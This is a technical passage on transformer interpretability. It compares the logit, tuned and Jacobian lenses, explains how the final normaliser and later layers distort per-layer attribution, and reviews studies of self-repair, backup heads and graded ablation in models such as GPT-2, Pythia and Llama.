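The unembedding matrix fits the coordinates of the final residual stream, but the architecture doesn't force earlier layers to use those coordinates. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that only the last layers have to align with the matrix.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured how far the coordinates shift between layers. For each layer of Pythia 12B, they computed the covariance matrix of the residual stream, which records how its entries vary together across a sample of text. Neighbouring layers had similar matrices, but the similarity fell with distance. They could see this drift only after setting aside two entries that appear at layer 4, whose very large variance swamps that of the others.

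This drift affects the logit lens. On an example text, the lens gives no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token in more than half of the layers is often the current input token. It also favours some tokens whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample, once with the lens and once with the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens typically gave a token 16 to 32 times too little probability. For comparison, the divergence between the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits.

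The unembedding matrix can also miss content in the stream that words in the vocabulary could describe. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, in which a connecting network turns patches of an image into vectors that a language model processes like word embeddings. They compared these vectors with those the same language model had produced while reading about three million image captions, and found the most similar ones. GPT-5 then judged whether the matching words described the patch. Averaged over 15 models and their layers, 68% of the patches were interpretable this way, compared with 24% for the logit lens, which multiplies the vectors by the unembedding matrix.

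Part of that gap may come from the candidate words, since captions mostly name visible things, while a vocabulary contains many word fragments. The models were also trained to predict captions rather than the next image patch, so the vectors at image positions are less likely to align with the unembedding matrix than those at text positions.

All of this evidence concerns the whole residual stream at some depth. It is a weaker objection to projecting one layer's output, because that output stays in the stream and the unembedding matrix eventually multiplies it. If a middle layer writes "Paris" in a form that the matrix doesn't pick up, the layer adds nothing directly to the logit of "Paris". The projection correctly attributes the direct contribution to the later layer that converts the information.

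The bias toward certain tokens does carry over to single layers, but it is easy to separate out. Write x̄ for the layer's mean output over a reference set. Because the projection C is linear,

C(x) = C(x̄) + C(x − x̄)

Suppose a layer's mean output contributes 1.5 to the logit of "the", and its output on one prompt contributes 1.7. Only 0.2 of the 1.7 is a response to the prompt. Replacing the layer's output with its mean (mean ablation) would also lower the logit by 0.2 if the later layers' outputs and the normaliser's scale stayed the same.

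### Outputs that serve later layers

Some layers affect the prediction by helping a later attention layer attend to the right position. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can read from, and gives the most weight to positions whose keys match the query. A layer that supplies part of a key or query can be essential even if its output contains no information about the next token.

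*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) shows this in small transformers, which it translates into short programs. One model with two attention layers copies lists without repeated numbers, such as 14, 23, 6, 9. Its first attention layer adds a record of the previous token at each position, so the position of the 6 holds a record of the 23. When the model has copied 14 and 23, its second attention layer attends to the position with a record of 23 and copies the 6 from there toward the output.

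Projecting the first layer's output at the current position would miss this. The layer has just written a record of 14 there, which plays no part in choosing 6. The record that matters is back in the original list, where it has no direct effect on this prediction. To find the program, Huang and colleagues replaced connections in the network with constants and kept only the ones the model needed. They did not keep the direct connection from the first layer to the logits, yet on at least 90% of the test sequences, the program gave the same predictions as the model at every position that counted.

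They interpret such outputs by what they match. Let s be the stream at the current position, x a layer's output at an earlier one, and Q and K the matrices that produce a head's queries and keys. With the normalisers treated as constants, x adds

(Qs) · (Kx)

to the head's attention score for the earlier position. This is a dot product like the one in the projected contribution, except that it compares x with a query instead of a token's direction in the unembedding matrix. It is the right way to read an output that a later head uses as a key.

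The difficulty is that the number of possible routes grows exponentially with depth. For a model with four layers of four heads that finds the most frequent character in a string, the full translation had more than 16 million lines, though Huang and colleagues reduced it to three. On the algorithmic tasks, the method worked only for models that could also handle inputs longer than those in training. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

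The projection includes side effects, which do reach the logits. If information that a later head uses also happens to add 0.5 to some token's score, the final logit contains that 0.5, so the term belongs in the sum. But this is a poor reason to describe the layer as promoting the token. One can test that directly by replacing the layer's output with a constant only on the route to the logits, as Huang and colleagues did, and checking whether the prediction changes.

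### Writes that clean up earlier writes

A layer may also lower a token's logit because it is removing something an earlier layer wrote. The residual stream has a limited number of dimensions, so clearing a direction after use lets later layers reuse it. Janiak and colleagues (2023) found attention heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove the output of earlier heads, and showed that direct logit attribution can mislead when it doesn't account for this removal.

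This is the erasure circuit again, though a real layer may remove only part of the earlier output. If an early layer's output x has a projected contribution of 2 and a later layer removes 90% of it, the scores are 2 and −1.8, which look like strong support and strong opposition. But together the layers add only 0.2 to the token's logit, and x may serve a purpose unrelated to the token. Ranking layers by the absolute size of their contributions would still put both near the top.

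The total is still correct, so scoring the two layers together fixes the problem. In the toy model, attention layer A contributes 1.333 and MLP layer M removes a third of that, so the pair contributes 0.889. If the later layer's negative contribution shrinks when the early layer's output is removed, as in the Chinchilla experiment, that is a sign of clean-up.

In a large model the pairing is less clear, since one layer may remove parts of several earlier outputs while writing something new. The later layer may also have learned to remove only half of x because removing that much was useful for prediction. In that case the layer does adjust the prediction, and its negative score describes its effect fairly.

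### Writes that act through the normaliser

The last mechanism is the only one in which the projection's arithmetic is incomplete, because it omits the layer's effect on the final normaliser. A layer can write in a direction that hardly changes any logit relative to the others but increases the stream's norm. The normaliser then divides the stream by a larger number, which shrinks all the centred logits.

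In the toy model, an added final layer N that writes (2, 2, 2) has a projected contribution of zero to every token, because its output projects equally onto all three logits. But N also changes the stream from (5, 1, 1) to (7, 3, 3), which raises the normaliser from 3 to 4.726. The first token's centred logit falls from 0.889 to 0.564 and its probability from 65% to 54%. Removing N would therefore raise the centred logit by 0.325, an effect the projection does not capture.

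Stolfo and colleagues (2024) found neurons in real language models that work in much the same way. These neurons have unusually large output weights, but they write mostly into directions that the unembedding matrix barely reads, and so adjust the model's confidence without favouring a particular token. (The toy layer's uniform write would do nothing in GPT-2, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries.)

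A whole layer's effect on the logits through the normaliser depends on the length of the layer's output. If the output is half as long as the rest of the residual stream and at right angles to it, removing it lowers the normaliser by about 11%. A token's centred logit of 10 would then rise to 11.2, even if the layer's projected contribution to it were zero.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured the normaliser's part when they removed one sentence at a time from a prompt with a yes/no question. They split the change in the log-odds, the difference between the logits of the two answers, into two terms. Let h be the stream before normalisation, r its normaliser and v the direction that separates the two answers, and mark the values after the change with a prime:

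change = (h − h′) · v / r + (h′ · v) × (1/r − 1/r′)

The projection captures the first term. The second term is the effect of rescaling, and it can be large even if h − h′ is at right angles to v. In the Llama and Qwen models tested, the rescaling term was 6.0% to 16.2% as large as the first term, and the two had opposite signs in about half the cases.

Those percentages, which suggest a modest correction, may not carry over to centred logits. The second term is proportional to the score that remains after the change. When a model is undecided between "yes" and "no", the log-odds are close to zero, so rescaling barely changes them. The centred logit of a top token is usually far from zero, so rescaling can change it more. Chlenski and colleagues also changed the prompt rather than a layer's output, so every layer responded, and the average is weak evidence about the few layers that may specialise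 in this effect.

Models without LayerNorm provide another check. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 to run with fixed normalisers, and the confidence neurons in those copies were inactive, as expected if the neurons act through the normaliser. The copies predicted text almost as well as the originals, so a model can learn to do without the mechanism, though the original GPT-2 may still have relied heavily on it.

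Huang and colleagues had to make the same replacement to extract their programs, and it sometimes changed a model's behaviour. On each of the eight algorithmic tasks where a model handled longer inputs, at least one such model kept its behaviour with fixed normalisers. On formal languages (sets of strings defined by simple rules), five of the 14 models that handled longer inputs behaved differently once the normalisers were fixed. Some small networks therefore depend on a normaliser that varies with the input, although these tests fixed every normaliser in the network, not only the final one.

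Measuring the direct effect with the normaliser recomputed solves this problem and takes little compute. For N, it gives the full loss of −0.325, so it makes sense to report the direct effect alongside the projected contribution.

### The tuned lens

Recomputing the normaliser doesn't help with middle layers whose output only becomes useful after later layers have processed it. Researchers have built lenses for these layers that estimate how the rest of the network would transform the residual stream.

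Belrose and colleagues start from the observation that the logit lens is equivalent to setting the outputs of all later layers to zero. If those outputs are far from zero on average, the final normalisation and unembedding receive a stream unlike any they received in training. The tuned lens therefore adds a trained vector u to stand in for the missing outputs. It also multiplies the stream by a trained matrix T, which converts the coordinates at that depth to those of the final layer:

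tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Th + u)

The matrix T and vector u together form a translator, and each depth has its own. Belrose and colleagues froze the model and trained the translators to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final prediction to the lens reading. Each translator starts as the identity, so before training the lens is an ordinary logit lens. The trained lens had much less token bias than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth. Directions in the residual stream that strongly affected the lens reading also tended to strongly affect the model's output.

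Subtracting the reading before a layer from the reading after it doesn't isolate the layer's contribution. If the layer adds x to the stream s, and the translators before and after it have the subscripts 1 and 2, the translated stream changes by

T₂x + (T₂ − T₁)s + (u₂ − u₁)

Only the first term comes from the layer's output. The second comes from reinterpreting what was already in the residual stream, and the third from replacing one constant with another. The final normalisation then mixes all three.

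The toy model shows how badly this can go. Suppose we train translators on the four contexts from the discussion of baselines, with a = 6 in three of them and a = −6 in the fourth:

| Component | Projected contribution | Change in tuned-lens reading |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −0.222 | 0.662 (first reading) |
| Attention layer A | 1.333 | 0.227 |
| Attention layer B | 0.222 | 0 |
| MLP layer M | −0.444 | 0 |
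| Sum (before rounding) | 0.889 | 0.889 |

Before A runs, the stream is the same in all four contexts, so the lens can at best give the average prediction. That average favours the first token, so the embedding gets credit for it even though it writes toward the other two. After A, the stream contains everything that determines the final prediction. A translator can reproduce the responses of B and M exactly, so the reading is already 0.889 and the remaining layers get no credit.

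Applying only T₂ to the layer's output and projecting the result avoids the changing translators. The division should use the normaliser of the translated stream, because scaling T and u together leaves the lens reading unchanged. In the toy model, the translator after A multiplies the first entry by 1/3 and adds 3. Multiplying A's output of 6 by 1/3 gives 2, for a score of 0.444. This equals the loss from setting A to zero when B and M respond and the normaliser stays at 3.

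The match is exact only because B and M respond linearly to A and no other information interferes with the translator. In a real model, T comes from correlations across a large body of text. If two pieces of information usually appear together in the stream, T may use one to predict the effect of the other, and a layer that writes only the first would get credit for both.

### Constants in place of later attention

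Li and Janson suggest a lens that uses more of the model's own machinery. Starting from the stream at the last position after some block, they replace the output of every later attention layer with a trained constant, but let the later MLP layers run as usual. For each later block i, with αᵢ as its constant and MLPᵢ as its MLP layer (including its input normalisation), the lens computes

s = hᵢ₋₁ + αᵢ

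hᵢ = s + MLPᵢ(s)

The model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix then turn the final result into a prediction. The constants are trained much like the optimal baselines, to minimise the divergence from the full model's prediction. There is only one vector to train per later block, compared with a full matrix for each tuned translator.

The lens measures how much of the prediction the stream already determines without further information from earlier positions. In GPT-2 XL, its error fell below 0.01 at around layer 35, while the tuned lens didn't reach that level even at the last layer. A translator left at its starting value would have no error at the end of the network, so the tuned lens in this comparison may have needed more training.

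Li and Janson also tested whether each lens uses the stream the same way the model does. They replaced the stream's value along one direction with its average and compared the resulting changes in the lens reading and the model's output. The lens with constants matched the model better at every layer, in both the size and direction of the change. Li and Janson suspect that the tuned lens sometimes picks up directions that merely predict what later attention layers will bring in.

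Subtracting this lens's readings from before and after an MLP layer can't measure that layer's contribution, because the layer runs in both cases. For an attention layer, the subtraction compares the layer's real output with a trained constant. However, the constants for the remaining layers also change between the two readings unless one keeps them fixed.

A cleaner method starts just after the layer and runs the lens twice with the same constants, once with the layer's real output and once with a baseline. In the toy model, with a baseline of zero and the normaliser fixed at 3, A scores 0.889, which is its direct contribution of 1.333 minus the 0.444 that M restores. B's response is left out. This is a valid measure of one layer in one context, but it falls between the direct and total effects because it excludes any effect that passes through later attention.

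### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimate the effect of later layers from derivatives instead of training a translator. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, it gives the rate at which each entry of the final stream changes when one nudges each entry of the stream at an earlier depth. The Jacobian lens averages this matrix over many contexts:

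J = average over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t of (∂ final stream at t′ / ∂ stream at t)

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W is again the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. When J is the identity, this is the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues compute J by averaging over a thousand prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that each prompt takes one backward pass for every entry of the stream, so GPT-2 small, with 768 entries, would need 768,000 passes for a thousand prompts, though these can be run in batches. Once J is computed, each reading takes one matrix multiplication.

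The lens can score a single layer because J is a fixed linear map. If x is the layer's output and J is the map for the depth just after that layer, the score is C(Jx), with no constant to subtract. Petrowitsch and colleagues also use the lens to decode single directions rather than whole streams. In the toy model, J multiplies A's write by 1/3, so A again scores 0.444.

However, the average discards the context. Suppose M responds to A in only half of all contexts. One unit written by A then adds 1/3 to the final stream when M responds and 2/3 when it doesn't, and J contains the average, 1/2. The lens score for A is 0.667 in every context, but the right score (with the normaliser at 3) is 0.444 when M responds and 0.889 when it doesn't. If an output raised a token in half of the contexts and lowered it equally in the rest, its lens score would be zero.

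Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over prompts because they want to know what a vector generally disposes the model to output, and a Jacobian from a single prompt would mix this with how the model uses the vector in that prompt. Contextual impact, however, is meant to measure that prompt-specific use. If J is the Jacobian of the prompt itself, taken only at the last position, C(Jx) becomes the gradient estimate from attribution patching with a zero baseline and a fixed normaliser, and it has the same errors when the change is large.

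The lens also counts effects on later positions, so a high score may mean that the model will use the word several tokens later. Gurnee and colleagues report that their qualitative results hold when they include only the current position. That version would be better for scoring one prediction. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens's readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable.

A newer version, the J++-lens, groups similar streams into eight clusters, computes a Jacobian for each and combines them, giving more weight to clusters with coherent readings. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that the result is still one matrix per depth. It reduces the noise but doesn't restore the lost context.

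### Where the lenses disagree

Gurnee and colleagues object that the tuned lens learns correlations rather than causes. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Gurnee's team found that on prompts requiring an unspoken intermediate step, the lens tends to show the final answer instead of that step. For example, a prompt might ask for the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood. A middle layer might write something that means "heart", and later layers might use this to produce "four". A tuned lens could show "four" at the middle layer if the residual stream already contains enough information to predict it.

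This is hardly a fault for the lens's original purpose, since Belrose and colleagues trained it to anticipate the final prediction, but it is a serious problem for assigning credit. It is also why the tuned lens gave B and M no credit in the toy model. But a lens that shows "heart" doesn't settle how much the layer contributed to "four" either. The same layer output would support "red" if the prompt asked for the organ's colour, so the layer's contribution depends on the context that an average removes.

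An independent replication on GPT-2 was less favourable to the Jacobian lens. It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 depths of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and the two lenses nearly tied at the other. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 50. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

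There are good reasons to doubt this test. Gurnee and colleagues present the readings as concepts the model is working with, which are often not the next token. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. A next-token test would count both as errors. The logit lens was also developed on GPT-2 and works unusually well there, so a correction had less to fix.

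But these reasons don't fully explain the Jacobian lens's worse results. It also did worse at predicting each of the next five tokens, a task closer to its stated purpose, and in the last layers, where Gurnee and colleagues say readings turn into next-token predictions. The replication used far fewer sequences than the original and much smaller models, so it mainly shows that the lens's advantage doesn't automatically extend to every model. Neither study tested how well a layer's score predicts the loss from removing that layer, the result that would matter most here.

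Sometimes the logit lens and the tuned lens give nearly identical results. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the logit lens to detect when a model has settled on an answer while still writing out its reasoning. The paper classified each step by whether the correct answer's probability was above a threshold. In four combinations of model and test, the tuned lens gave the same classification at least 99.2% of the time.

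Such high agreement may partly reflect how easy the classification is. If the answer's probability is far below the threshold at most steps, even quite different lenses will agree on nearly all of them. Patchscopes, which inserts a vector from the stream into another prompt and has the model express it in words, agreed with the logit lens on only 75.6% of steps at middle depth. On almost all the other steps, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens didn't. For the whole stream, at least, the unembedding matrix seems more likely to miss an answer that is present than to show one that isn't.

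## Whether later layers repair the loss or were already opposing the layer

The loss on removing a layer can be much smaller than the layer's projected contribution, even when the projection measures its output correctly. Later layers may adapt to the removal by replacing some of the missing support for the token, in which case the loss understates what the layer does in the clean run. Or they may oppose the layer in every run, so that its net contribution was already small. The loss is then a fair measure of that net contribution, and the projection overstates it.

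### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The idea of repair comes from a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Wang and colleagues (2022) used the term "name movers" for the heads that copy this name to the end of the sentence. When they replaced the name movers' outputs with average values, other heads ("backup name movers"), mostly in later layers, began to copy the name instead. The same ablation also weakened the two heads that lower the correct name's score, so repair and existing opposition were both possible explanations even in this early example.

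Later layers can learn to compensate without dropout, since Chinchilla's did so when trained without it. Dropout had been proposed as a reason for the backup heads because a model that often loses its main head during training benefits from a second one with the same ability. It may still have strengthened the compensation in GPT-2. Training two copies of one model, one with dropout and one without, would settle whether dropout has that effect.

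Backup heads are harder to explain in models trained without dropout. Training never removes the main head, so it doesn't reward a backup that does nothing in ordinary runs. The backups must either do something useful on other text or respond to the ablation as a side effect of something else.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether compensation depends on narrow prompts or on removing whole layers. They replaced one attention head's output at a time with its output from unrelated text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. The text came from the Pile, a large mixed collection on which the Pythia models trained. They define

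self-repair = change in the token's logit − change in the head's projected contribution

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For a head that supports the token, a negative value means later components together contributed less to the logit without it, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage.

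For many heads in the later layers of every model, removing the head lowered the token's logit by less, on average, than the head had directly added to it. The repair was only partial, since the logit still fell noticeably. It also varied greatly between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the logit hardly recovered, and sometimes it ended up higher than in the clean run. One head in Pythia-410M made large contributions to the right token, but their size didn't predict how far the logit would fall when the head was removed.

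Rushing and Nanda had suspected that the weak correlation in Chinchilla came from the drastic step of removing a whole layer at once, but removing single heads gave the same weak correlation. They reject any rule such as "late heads are repaired by 70%", so researchers can't calculate a projected contribution from a loss by assuming a standard rate of repair. They think the problem is smaller for researchers who only want to know which heads matter, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that even a large underestimate would leave them near the top.

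### How the normaliser offsets a loss

Some of the repair didn't come from later layers. In the Pythia models, the attention and MLP layers of a block run in parallel on the same input, so only the final normalisation comes after the attention heads in the last block. For many of those heads, ablation still lowered the token's logit by less than the head had directly added to it.

This follows from the arithmetic of the last step. Let Y be the token's clean centred logit, x the removed output and b its replacement. The normaliser is r in the clean run and r′ after the ablation. No later layer responds to the ablation.

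1. Before the division by the normaliser, the token's clean score is r × Y.
2. The replacement changes that score to r × (Y − C(x) + C(b)), because the projected contribution C already includes a division by r.
3. The model now divides by r′, so the new logit is (r / r′) × (Y − C(x) + C(b)).
4. Subtracting this from Y gives the loss:

loss on removal = (r / r′) × (C(x) − C(b)) − (r / r′ − 1) × Y

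This is Rushing and Nanda's formula with the sign reversed. When r′ is smaller than r, the first term increases the direct loss, but the second scales up the logit the token already had. If the replacement contributes nothing to the token, the two together reduce the loss by

(r / r′ − 1) × (Y − C(x))

A smaller normaliser therefore raises the token's centred logit only if that logit would still be positive without the component. This is why, in the toy model, it reduces the loss from removing attention layer B but increases the direct loss from removing attention layer A.

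Suppose a token has a centred logit of 10, of which one head contributes 1. If removing the head shrinks the normaliser by about 3.2%, the remaining 9 grows to 9.3, so 30% of the head's contribution comes back without any other part of the model changing.

Removing a head that writes strongly toward the right token usually shrinks the normaliser. Rushing and Nanda suggest that such a head's output often points the same way as those of other components that support the token, so removing it shortens the residual stream. They measured this for one head in the last block of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The normaliser shrank on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with a resampled one, 98.75% with the mean and 100% with zero. For another head in that block, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of a token the head had been supporting. Rushing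 and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normaliser fixed.

Across many layers and models, the normaliser offset about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this figure directional rather than precise. They divided the normaliser's effect by the head's direct effect on each token, which produced extreme values. Before averaging, they set ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 100% to 100%, which hides cases where the normaliser added to the loss. They point out that the average could also arise if the normaliser offset the whole direct effect on about 30% of tokens and did little on the rest.

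In their discussion, they also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which would be a different quantity. For example, if self-repair offsets 60% of a head's direct effect and the normaliser offsets 30%, the normaliser accounts for half of the self-repair. On either reading, part of the apparent adaptation is a side effect of rescaling.

### Neurons that write against the token

The final MLP layer also contributes to repair. Rushing and Nanda removed a head just before the last block of Pythia-160M and examined the tokens for which the last MLP layer compensated most. They split that layer's output into contributions from its 3,072 neurons. On many of these tokens, the neuron whose contribution rose most had opposed the token in the clean run and opposed it less after the ablation. They call such neurons erasure neurons and their reduced opposition "anti-erasure".

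The MLP layer as a whole nearly always supported the token in the clean run. A later layer with a positive projected contribution may therefore still have been opposing an earlier one, because its other neurons can outweigh the erasure.

Picking the neuron with the largest rise on each token favours neurons that started low, even if part of the change is random. A neuron's typical contribution across many tokens is a fairer test. By that measure, the neurons that repaired most were usually erasure neurons in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, but in Llama-7B only the top-ranked neuron was.

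A few neurons can do a lot of the repair. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, but after the removal of one late head, the neuron that repaired the most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens examined. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed slightly, but their effects largely cancelled out. The neurons that repaired the most also varied with the prompt. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens.

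### Layers that improve a running guess

Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain repair with the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a guess at the next token and many layers reduce whatever error remains. Suppose an early layer adds a signal that the sentence needs a name, and several later heads can supply one. The first head to do so also removes the signal or adds another indicating that the name has been supplied. If researchers remove that head, the original signal remains and the next capable head responds to it, so the explanation does not require a dedicated backup head.

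The backup name movers fit this description. They sometimes copy names on ordinary text, so they are useful even without ablation. They also began to copy the name when the researchers gave them the stream that the name movers normally read. However, that intervention skips every layer in between, and such a large disturbance could cause some of the effect.

In another experiment, researchers added a head's own output to its input. One head in GPT-2 medium then wrote less toward the token, in proportion to the amount added. This would be expected if the head's output signals that a task is complete. But other heads wrote more, which this hypothesis doesn't obviously predict.

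Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis as a general rule. Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that two common kinds of head didn't seem to have backups. One kind records the previous token, and the other, called an induction head, continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Some tasks also need several heads to act in a particular order, and later layers can't easily repeat the whole chain. The hypothesis is more plausible for simple jobs that heads in several layers can do.

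If this explanation is right, the name movers' output was already suppressing the backup heads in the clean run, so an ablation reveals an existing response rather than creating a new one.

### Ablation as a dose

In a preprint from October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent repair comes from later components that were already opposing the layer. They changed the signal gradually because removing it completely tests only one changed value, which can't show whether a later component switches on when the signal disappears or always responds in proportion to it.

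They asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they found one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for 53% to 57% of the difference between the two answers' scores. With m halfway between a core neuron's values on the two statements, they set the neuron to

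m + λ × (clean value − m)

λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its clean value, at 0 it has the same value for both statements, and at −1 it has its value from the partner statement.

Every replacement value corresponds to a dose. In the toy model, if the pair consists of contexts with a = 6 and a = −6, zero ablation is a dose of 0, and the mean of the four reference contexts, a = 3, is a dose of 0.5. A donor with a = 6 is a dose of 1, so it removes nothing, and a donor with a = −6 is a dose of −1. The same method can give different doses on different prompts. In GPT-2's name task, replacing one name mover's value with its mean gave a typical dose of about 0, but for 40% of sentence pairs the dose was above 1 or below −1.

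Ahmad and colleagues then measured later "directions", which are single neurons or similarly small parts of attention and MLP layers. At each dose, they replaced a direction's value with the one from the partner statement, where they had shifted the core by the opposite amount, and recorded how much the right answer's lead shrank. They propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

contribution = own part + slope × λ

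A direction with a negative slope, called a counterweight, contributes more to the answer as the core's signal weakens. A direction with a positive slope, called a relay, passes the core's signal on. One counterweight, a neuron in Gemma-2-9B, lowered the right answer's lead by 1.42 on true statements in the clean run but raised it by 0.47 when the core was fully swapped.

Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This test did not check whether the contributions followed a straight line, so the researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation (R²) at these new doses, depending on the model.

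The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small's name task, swapping the signal from two name movers. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers and can respond to the swap. Seven of them followed the proposed line, all as counterweights. Two others hardly responded, and the tenth followed a curve that became a straight line once the researchers also controlled a head it depended on.

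That controlling head had the steepest slope by far, −0.886. It is one of the two heads that normally lower the right name's score, and it suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. The slopes of the five backup heads that followed the line add up to only −0.305, though this sum is rough because the effects can overlap. Even in the circuit where backup heads were first named, most of the measured compensation seems to come from weaker opposition.

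### Fixed opposition that looks like repair

The toy model shows how a constant response can look like repair. When we zero attention layer A, attention layer B seems to take over and MLP layer M stops opposing the token, but both still follow the same rule as in the clean run. For every unit A writes, each writes a third of a unit less toward the token, so A's 6 units add a net total of only 2 to the final stream. With the normaliser fixed at 3, removing A causes a drop of 0.444, which is exactly what those 2 units contribute.

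Suppose instead that B is a real emergency backup, which writes 1 while A writes anything at all and switches to 3 only when A is silent. Zeroing A gives the same result as before. The difference appears when we weaken A in steps and let M and the normaliser respond as usual:

| What A writes | B writes (constant slope) | Loss | B writes (emergency backup) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (clean) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
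| 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.032 | 1 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.072 | 1 | 0.193 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.124 | 1 | 0.418 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.193 | 3 | 0.193 |

If later layers respond to A's output with a constant slope, the loss grows steadily as more of that output is removed. If they act as an emergency backup, removing three quarters of A's output does more damage than removing all of it, by a factor of more than two. Distinguishing these cases takes a few partial ablations rather than a single ablation.

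B and M have the same negative slope, although B supports the token in the clean run and M writes against it. So a negative slope doesn't imply a negative projected contribution. Ahmad and colleagues' measure would count B as opposing the token, because B writes 5 in the partner context, where A writes −6, and giving B that value would raise the token's logit. Their finding that counterweights already oppose the answer in the clean run therefore means that the counterweights' partner values would help the answer more than their clean values do. A counterweight can still support the answer in the clean run, as B does.

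### How far the dose results reach

The main weakness of the straight-line evidence is that the lines are averages over 478 to 598 pairs of statements in each model. If a later neuron switched on suddenly for every pair, but at a different dose each time, its average contribution would still rise gradually. Plotting curves for individual prompts would show whether this happens. It would also test Ahmad and colleagues' explanation for the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, that random replacements deliver a different dose each time. This explanation is plausible, but Ahmad and colleagues didn't test it on the Pile.

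The new doses also lay between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would fit fairly well. A quadratic through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error. Most of the responses flattened out beyond a dose of −1. In the name task, leaving the clean run out of the fit made two of the later heads lose their reliable slopes and gave a reliable slope to one head that the swap couldn't affect.

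The study covers a single answer position in a true/false task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected directions that promote or suppress words related to truth. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may therefore not hold for the rest of the network. A component that is inactive in the clean run and becomes active only after an ablation would contradict their account, and they acknowledge that their results don't rule this out.

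If every part of a layer responded linearly, the whole layer would too, but the directions tested in these experiments are only a few of the thousands of parts in each layer. For attention layer 23 in Chinchilla, the projected contribution explained 92% of the variance in compensation, as it would if the slope were nearly constant. The weaker fits for other layers suggest that their slopes vary between prompts or that something else contributes.

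### Why one study finds 30% and the other at most 4.5%

Ahmad and colleagues calculate that rescaling by the final normaliser explains at most 4.5% of the change in a counterweight's contribution. This percentage refers to something different from Rushing and Nanda's 30%, so the two don't conflict.

Rushing and Nanda measured the effect of rescaling on the token's whole remaining logit, as a share of the missing head's contribution. Ahmad and colleagues measured its effect on one later direction's contribution, as a share of the total change in that contribution. In the earlier example, a 3.2% smaller normaliser adds 0.3 to a remaining logit of 9, which is 30% of the missing head's contribution of 1. The same rescaling would change a later neuron's contribution only from −1 to −1.033. If that contribution actually rose to 0.5, the total change would be 1.5, and the effect of rescaling would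 be about 2% of that size and in the opposite direction.

The interventions also differ in how they affect the stream's length. Deleting an output usually shortens the stream, but swapping in a value from the opposite statement may not, and a strong enough swap lengthens it. The 4.5% comes from a swap that lengthened the stream, at a dose of −7 in Qwen2.5-7B. At a dose of −1, rescaling explained at most 0.6% of the change in the three counterweights checked, each in a different model. Ahmad and colleagues agree that experiments that delete a component still need to control for the normaliser.

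### Opposition across the whole network

Large amounts of opposition to the predicted token are normal in language models. Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* added up everything that neurons and attention channels write toward or against that token in 18 models. For every unit of net support, they typically wrote about eight units toward the token and seven against it. In a model that Oskin trained with GPT-2 small's architecture, the opposition was 20 times the net support.

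Oskin also removed the strongest supporters from that model, in sets of 4, 16 and 64. The token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of what they had written toward it. Most of the opposition doesn't seem to be specific to any token, since even a plausible rival gets no more of it than other tokens do, so it probably wasn't a response to those supporters in particular. Opposition can make the drop after an ablation smaller only if it weakens when the layer's output does.

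Another of Oskin's results suggests that whole layers might respond in this proportional way. About three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear function of the stream it receives, whatever token the model is about to predict. If the layer's effect on the token is also linear, a later layer will offset the same share of an earlier layer's output at every dose. But the remaining quarter is large enough to include a backup that switches on, especially since a layer's support for one token may be a small part of what it adds.

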